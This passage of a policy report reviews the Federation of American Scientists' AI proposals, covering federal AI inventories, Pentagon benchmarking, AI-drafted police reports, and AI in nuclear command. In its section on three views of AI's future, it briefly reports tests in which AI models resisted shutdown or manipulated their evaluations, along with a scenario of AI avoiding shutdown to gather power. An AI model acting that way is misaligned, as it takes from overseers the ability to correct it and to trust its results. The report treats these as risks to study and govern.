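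OMB also merged Biden's two risk categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting," into the single high-impact category. Among the uses Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Friedler thinks this is a poor test, because AI often informs a person who then decides, and it is hard to say which of them was the principal basis. It would be easier to ask whether the AI played any part.

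Langevin also found that the new rules no longer require a plain-language public notice or let people opt out of certain AI decisions, although people can still appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the remaining safeguards to high-impact systems or stop using them. The General Services Administration told FedScoop that it had not had to end any use, but its inventory does not sort uses by risk.

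### Testing AI before the Defense Department buys it

The inventories don't cover the Defense Department, whose spending drove a more than twelvefold rise in the value of federal AI contracts between 2022 and 2023. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a member of the first AI safety fellowship cohort proposed continuous benchmarking as a check on the department's AI. Benchmarking means giving different AI models the same tasks and scoring them in the same way. The department began a pilot with the company Scale AI in 2024, but the fellow considers such efforts too narrow and too dependent on vendors, and wants the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to take the lead instead.

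Vendors would have to test their products against benchmarks before the department awarded a contract. The tests would run through Tradewinds, a platform the department already uses to buy technology quickly, and purchasing officers would attend workshops on how to use the scores. Because commercial tests of general knowledge would not be enough, the fellow wanted benchmarks that check, for example, whether a model identifies objects correctly in satellite images, follows the rules of engagement and responds fast enough in a crisis.

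An internal team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, would also attack each model to find its weaknesses, because it knows about classified threats that a vendor could not fully reproduce. The results would go into a central repository, where officials could track a model across versions and look for problems that might arise when several models work together. Testing would continue after purchase, since performance can decline as conditions change. The fellow acknowledged that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests.

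The plan's most original proposal is to score people and AI together. In a Pentagon research program on air combat, test pilots were often too quick to override the AI flying the aircraft because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A benchmark of the AI alone would not have revealed this problem.

The fellow asked for another $10 million to add to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research, perhaps from the $500 million set aside for AI at the military's combatant commands. This looks too low, though the memo presents it as a starting point. The fellow says benchmarking one advanced model can cost millions, so the money would not go far if the department had to test many products repeatedly. It is unclear whether the department has adopted any of the plan.

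### Finding people to do the work

Each agency needs someone who understands AI systems well enough to buy and supervise them. A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes an AI Corps that would place specialists in the agencies of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to give hands-on help. The memo's main case study is the Food and Drug Administration. Corps members might also improve models of disease outbreaks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or analyze genetic data at the National Institutes of Health.

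HHS (2025) included talent among the areas where it was working to remove barriers to AI, but there is no sign that it has created a corps. The closest precedent, the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, is on Langevin's list of digital teams that the government slashed in 2025. The Biden administration had recruited at least 200 AI specialists and supporting staff, but many were still on probation when the cuts came, which made them easy to dismiss. The Trump administration's replacement program, Tech Force, hires mostly early-career technologists for two years. Langevin thinks this is too limited, because agencies also need people who stay and learn how the institution works.

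The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) aims, among other things, to get agencies the technical help and talent they need for AI, and it has its own Talent Hub. It is unclear how many AI specialists, if any, the Talent Hub has helped to place.

State and local governments have even fewer experts. Another memo from the Federation of American Scientists, written for the incoming administration in 2025, proposed expanding an existing AI center at the General Services Administration to help them. Fellows serving one or two years would advise groups of local officials on real purchases, from choosing a product to negotiating maintenance. The officials would remain free to ignore the advice. It is also unclear whether the administration adopted this proposal.

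### SOURCE CODE and the decision to use AI at all

The ten fairness memos came out between June 8 and 11, 2026, with support from the Kapor Foundation, according to *Source Code* (2026) from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They came from a policy sprint, part of a two-year initiative announced in FAS's *Policy Sprint*. FAS groups the proposals under government use of AI, public engagement, rules for particular sectors, and remedies for people harmed by AI.

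FAS emphasizes institutions and procedures because people disagree about what fairness means. Its framing report cites COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants, so they were fair by one definition, but Black defendants were twice as likely to be labeled high-risk. No technical fix can settle which definition should apply, so someone has to decide and be accountable for it.

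Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch wrote the memo for state leaders. They complain that officials accept vendors' promises and go straight to how to use AI, without asking why they need it or whether to use it at all. They propose four steps:

1. The agency identifies a specific problem with the people it affects, and listens to any solutions they prefer that do not involve AI.
2. It publishes an assessment of the system's evidence, costs, risks and alternatives, and invites public comment. A vendor could not use trade secrets to prevent a meaningful review.
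3. It goes ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh" the potential harms.
4. It reviews the system within two years and stops using it if it no longer meets that standard.

Some uses would be prohibited from the start, including social scoring, emotion recognition, facial surveillance and predictive policing. States would publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems, and officials and the public could take action when an agency broke the rules.

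The right to enforce is important because agencies would otherwise judge their own purchases. Self-reporting has already failed in California, where a state law required an inventory of high-risk automated systems. Officials gathered the information largely through email surveys, and the first report found no such systems, despite well-known examples. The plan's main weakness is the third step, because "substantially outweigh" has no fixed meaning when the benefit is faster service and the harm is a loss of privacy, and a small agency may lack the staff to make a serious assessment. The memo carries a notice that it represents only its authors' views.

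Some of the proposals in Wilneida Negrón's *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, apply to governments as employers. Oregon state workers won a $15 million settlement over wage errors after the state introduced new payroll software. Negrón wants public employers and contractors to buy only payroll systems that record every change to a worker's hours or pay and the rule that triggered it. If the record was missing, the law would presume that the worker's reasonable account was correct, which would give employers a reason to keep good records.

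FAS promoted the memos at a Capitol Hill briefing that drew 99 people, according to the event page for FAS's *Source Code*. None of the memos appears to have been adopted yet, but they are only six months old.

### AI-written police reports

*How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Jon Peha, examines AI-drafted police reports, from the software that writes them to their use in court. Several companies sell software that drafts these reports from an officer's notes, a spoken interview or body-camera recordings. The officer is supposed to correct the draft and sign it. Vendors claim time savings of 80% to 90%, but the most rigorous study Peha found showed none.

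Peha organized a research project on these tools at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. The researchers produced reports with three kinds of generative AI and found material errors. In one assault case, they supplied the fact that the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had *refused* to go. A defense lawyer could use that sentence to suggest the injuries were minor.

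The researchers then asked experienced officers to correct reports that contained false statements, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so they might do better on the job. Still, the results are a serious warning for any department that relies on the officer's signature as its safeguard.

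Peha proposes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, test every product on the market and publish the results, as NIST does for facial recognition. The institute would also fund research on how to train officers and whether the tools save time. Each police department would then write its own plan. A department might begin with traffic incidents and leave felony arrests until later, ban public chatbots, and state on each report what the AI did. To check quality, it could compare reports with video, or plant errors in drafts and see whether officers catch them.

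The institute would inform the country's 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and local officials, usually police chiefs, would decide what to do. The federal government would not enforce this. The approach suits small departments that want to act responsibly but have no AI experts, and about three-quarters of departments have fewer than 25 officers. It does little about departments that, as Peha reports, have deliberately concealed their use of AI.

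Binding rules have come from the states. Utah and California require a disclaimer on reports written with AI. Utah also makes the author certify that the report is accurate, and California makes agencies keep the AI's first draft and a record of later changes. Peha approves of both laws but does not ask for a federal version. It is unclear whether the Justice Department has acted on the proposal.

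### Faster adoption or stronger safeguards

The Trump administration wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new rules, the White House promised to remove "burdensome agency reporting requirements" and cited benefits such as software that helps doctors find lung nodules in veterans. A slow approval process can also do harm if it keeps such a tool out of hospitals.

Most of the FAS writers argue that safeguards speed up adoption. The defense fellow says early tests eliminate poor products before they lead to expensive contract changes. Peha expects police departments to adopt AI with more confidence once they have reliable evidence, and Langevin warns that people will resist AI in public services if they don't trust it.

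The argument works best for defense, because the department itself suffers when a weapon or planning tool fails. An agency that wrongly denies someone benefits may not notice the mistake, so it has less reason to pay for tests. Agencies also haven't waited for public trust before using more AI. Reported federal use grew by about 70% in a year, although only 44% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI effectively, according to a Pew survey that Langevin cites. Brookings does list low public trust among the obstacles to adoption, along with staff shortages, procurement problems and a cautious culture.

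Ozer and Hirsch accept more openly that safeguards may hinder adoption. Their process would stop some purchases and ban others outright, so a state that followed it would probably adopt AI more slowly. They think this is better than buying a system like Michigan's and then paying to replace it.

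## AI and global security, and how outsiders place FAS

FAS's work on AI and weapons deals with mistakes that no agency could correct afterward. Most of it comes from the project that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded with its 2024 grant.

### The project and its workshops

FLI funded the project and was also a partner in it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) initially planned workshops, policy sprints, fellowships and research, ending with a summit in Washington. Jon Wolfsthal, who directed FAS's Global Risk program at the time, has since left that post. Yong-Bee Lim, the program's associate director, led the project that produced FAS's final report, *Converging Risks* (2026). Stephenson was on the core team, and Andrew Reddie, founder of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, was its senior adviser.

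Lim's team held six roundtables and gave six briefings to policymakers. More than 300 people attended the workshops, from government, AI companies, universities and advocacy groups. The Federation of American Scientists' project page, *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025), lists six workshop memos. Two are about nuclear weapons, including one on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems leaders use to detect attacks and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The others cover military uses of AI, biology, cyber operations and artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI as capable as people at cognitive tasks.

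The two nuclear memos are useful but fairly loose records of expert opinion. Their writers attribute most views to "participants" and rarely say how many agreed.

### Three views of AI's future

*Converging Risks* starts from a disagreement that Lim's team does not try to settle, about what kind of technology AI is.

People who hold the "mirage" view think AI is mostly hype. They compare AI to cryptocurrency and think test scores make limited systems look more capable than they are. They worry about fraud, wasted investment and governments buying products that don't work. On the "normal technology" view, AI is more like electricity, which changed the economy over decades as factories reorganized around it. In this view, the dangers come from people and institutions that trust AI too much, install it badly or use it to attack others.

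The "autonomous power" view holds that AI may become an actor in its own right. AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up, and a capable system with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. People might then lose control of it, which could be fatal for humanity.

The Federation of American Scientists team works mainly with the second and third views because they show global risks most clearly. This reasoning is slightly circular, since the view that AI is overrated will always look less useful in a report about AI's dangers. It also undervalues the skeptics, who worry about systems that work much less well than their buyers believe. A warning system with that flaw could be disastrous in a nuclear crisis.

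The third view has more direct evidence now than it had in May 2026. Lim's team relied partly on controlled tests in which AI models resisted shutdown or manipulated their evaluations, and noted that critics dispute what such tests prove. The Hugging Face attack happened that summer.

Lim's team wants policymakers to ask who any proposal treats as the actor, what evidence it relies on, what would count against it, and whether better evidence will arrive in time to change course. The last question is the hardest to answer, because waiting for proof makes sense only to someone who expects AI to improve slowly rather than in a sudden jump.

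### How a false warning could spread

To analyze the dangers, the Federation of American Scientists team borrows a formula from national security planning:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the actors who might cause harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting damage. A false nuclear warning shows how the three interact.

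The United States already uses an older, rule-based kind of AI to combine early-warning data from several command centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The 30 participants in the February 2025 workshop behind this memo generally considered that use low-stakes. They were more worried about generative AI, and about any AI that advises on targets or decisions. But participants in a larger workshop a year later thought that using AI to merge early-warning sensor data could make an accident more likely, according to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

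Suppose a newer, more opaque system does this work and reports a probable missile launch during a crisis. The cause might be a real missile, a broken sensor, conditions absent from the system's training data, or false data planted by an enemy. The officers on duty cannot trace how the system reached its answer, and they have few if any past cases of AI-supported decisions in a nuclear crisis to guide them. Some will trust the machine because it seems objective, while others who have seen it fail may ignore a true warning.

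False alarms long predate modern AI. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer who received the report, correctly judged it false. An opaque AI system might give an officer in Petrov's position a more authoritative-looking warning and make the error harder to find.

Next, leaders have less time to decide. Supporters of AI in NC3 hope it will give leaders longer to think by detecting attacks sooner, but some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that rapid analysis would encourage rapid decisions and use up the time saved. Leaders in a hurry consult fewer people, check less, and may worry that delay looks weak. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2026 argued that slowness can itself calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats adoption as a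 race, encourages speed instead.

The leaders in this example put their forces on higher alert as a precaution but do not launch anything. Their rival sees the forces move but doesn't know about the doubtful warning, so it may conclude that an attack is coming. It may even wrongly believe that the other side has connected its warning system to an automatic launch. It raises its own alert, which the first country takes as confirmation of the original warning. If either side also fears that AI can locate its hidden weapons, it has a reason to use them before it loses them.

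Each step is plausible, but nobody has shown AI setting off such a chain of events in practice. AI might also prevent some false alarms by processing sensor data better, as participants in the 2026 workshop recognized. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall probably depends on details of design and training that outsiders cannot see.

Other specialists have similar concerns. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across NC3 could give leaders false confidence in their information. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, but that AI still makes people more likely to start a war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes an April 2025 workshop on the same subject, attended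 by more than 60 people. FAS is therefore in the mainstream of this field, and has contributed mainly by connecting nuclear specialists with people who work on AI.

### Rules for AI in nuclear command

Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed US guidance for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Four of the five major nuclear powers had declared that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what this meant in practice. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI, and the Federation of American Scientists team saw this as an opportunity for the government to write the rules before it installs the technology. Hays (2026) also wrote about AI and NC3 modernization for FAS in *On the Precipice*.

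FAS recommended keeping AI away from launch authority, training people to work with AI under stress, and opening talks with other nuclear powers. It also wanted officials to compare each AI proposal with simpler ways to get the same benefit, such as a change in doctrine. This last recommendation is the most practical, because a rule that removes the pressure to respond at once might give a president more time than a faster computer would, and with less risk.

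A separate Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, addresses the missing guidance. It involves the Pentagon's nuclear policy office and U.S. Strategic Command, and covers hazards such as invented outputs, software flaws and damage to a country's ability to strike back after an attack.

Participants in the 2026 workshop also warned about borrowing from nuclear history. Governments built and controlled the bomb, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and sell it for ordinary uses. Participants doubted that an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs, would suit AI. They preferred to start with voluntary limits by companies and small agreements between governments.

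### What the multiplication adds

The Federation of American Scientists team assigns no numbers to threat, vulnerability or consequence, so nobody can use the formula to calculate a risk. But because the formula multiplies the three terms, cutting any one cuts the whole risk in proportion, and increases compound. If AI raised each term by a quarter, risk would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95).

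Both claims are useful as rough guides, but they can mislead when applied to AI because it can change all three terms at once. Suppose there is an even chance that AI leaves every term at 1 or raises every term to 3. Each term then averages 2, and an analyst who studied them separately would multiply the averages and get 8. The actual risk is either 1 or 27, which averages 14. Estimating the terms separately leaves out the danger that all three rise together, which worries Lim's team most.

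The false warning is an even more awkward case because Lim's team also defines threat as intent multiplied by capability. In the example, nobody intends to attack when the alarm sounds, so threat is zero and, on a literal reading, so is the risk. Counting the rival's missiles and general hostility as a constant threat would avoid this, but the term would then no longer distinguish a dangerous night from a quiet one.

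Lim's team concedes much of this. It calls the formula a heuristic, cites published criticism of it and notes that AI can blur the line between a threat and a vulnerability. The formula still works as a checklist, which officials can use to look for ways to reduce harm even when they cannot stop an attacker. It doesn't help them choose among the team's recommendations, because the team finds that all of them affect all three terms. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, offers a more usable test for nuclear cases. Its three factors are the role of humans, how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. An official could use the first two to compare designs for a warning system.

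### Biology

The formula works better for biological weapons, where the danger usually starts with someone who wants to do harm. The FAS team thinks AI can give such a person knowledge that used to be hard to get. Laboratory skill, practical experience and materials remain serious obstacles. The team's worst case is an attack that develops faster than health authorities can detect, trace and respond to it.

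The report does not estimate how much AI helps an attacker. It argues that the usual evidence is weak because answering virology questions well does not necessarily show that a model can help someone carry out dangerous work. It calls for tests that measure how far AI removes the real obstacles to such work.

They recommend screening synthetic DNA orders, watching for unusual activity in biological supply chains, and improving laboratory safety and outbreak response. Several of these measures would also help against natural epidemics and accidents, so the case for them does not depend on a precise forecast of AI's abilities.

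### The foundation and five pillars

*Converging Risks* ends with a program for government. Its foundation is expertise: a larger CAISI, a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies, and trusted channels to AI companies and other governments. As a model, the Federation of American Scientists team points to the work of Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear safeguards for AI models. Five "pillars" rest on this foundation:

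1. The government tests whether AI is reliable in real use, and watches for early signs of rapid change, such as AI doing more of the research that improves AI.
2. Developers protect model weights, limit dangerous abilities and write safety plans. Controls on advanced chips slow the spread of the most capable systems.
3. Institutions apply stricter rules to riskier uses. Anyone who supervises an AI system must have the time, information, authority and training to overrule it.
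4. Trusted defenders get powerful cyber and biological tools before attackers can.
5. Governments prepare for failure with backup systems, crisis communications, and ways to interrupt or shut down an AI system.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is the Federation of American Scientists' short version for policymakers, written by Reddie, Stephenson and Lim. It has six recommendations instead of five because it separates testing from early warning.

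The program combines many ideas that outside writers first published through FAS, including CAISI+, the national AI laboratory and the incident-reporting hub. This is the closest FAS has come to turning its memos into one plan, but Lim's team leaves open whether the new testing capacity should sit at Commerce, Energy, Defense or somewhere else. The program also sets no budget or deadlines, so FAS's criticism of the AI Action Plan applies to it too.

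### FAS among AI policy groups

Independent assessments of FAS's AI program are scarce, and FAS describes itself differently to different audiences. It calls itself a think tank concerned with "mitigating global catastrophic threats" in the Global Risk reports, and a science and technology policy organization in the announcement of its May 2026 gala. The second description fits the whole AI program better, because much of the program concerns schools, police and public services.

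The guest lists are some indirect evidence of how outsiders see FAS. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, contributed to the February 2026 nuclear workshop. Named contributors to the wider project include the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. People who disagree sharply about AI evidently accept FAS's invitations, though FAS notes that taking part does not imply endorsement.

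Its funding links FAS to the part of the field most worried about extreme risks. FLI is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. *Converging Risks* does not call for a pause, and Lim's team writes that the aim "cannot simply be to slow all AI capability." FLI's money probably influenced what FAS studied more than what it concluded. FAS had paid little attention to severe AI risks before the grant, and its later fairness memos had a different funder.

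Correa sits on the board of the Institute for Progress, which connects FAS to a group more interested in scientific progress and government capacity. The institute's support for a larger CAISI is therefore not fully independent confirmation of FAS's case.

At the gala, the Federation of American Scientists gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It praised Blackburn for helping to defeat a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and Blumenthal for bills that include an AI risk-evaluation program at the Energy Department. It also honored Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. FAS chose the winners, so the awards are better evidence of the alliances it wants than of its reputation. The choice of Meserole is in slight tension with its advice that government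 should not rely entirely on companies' assurances, although FAS also wants officials and developers to talk more.
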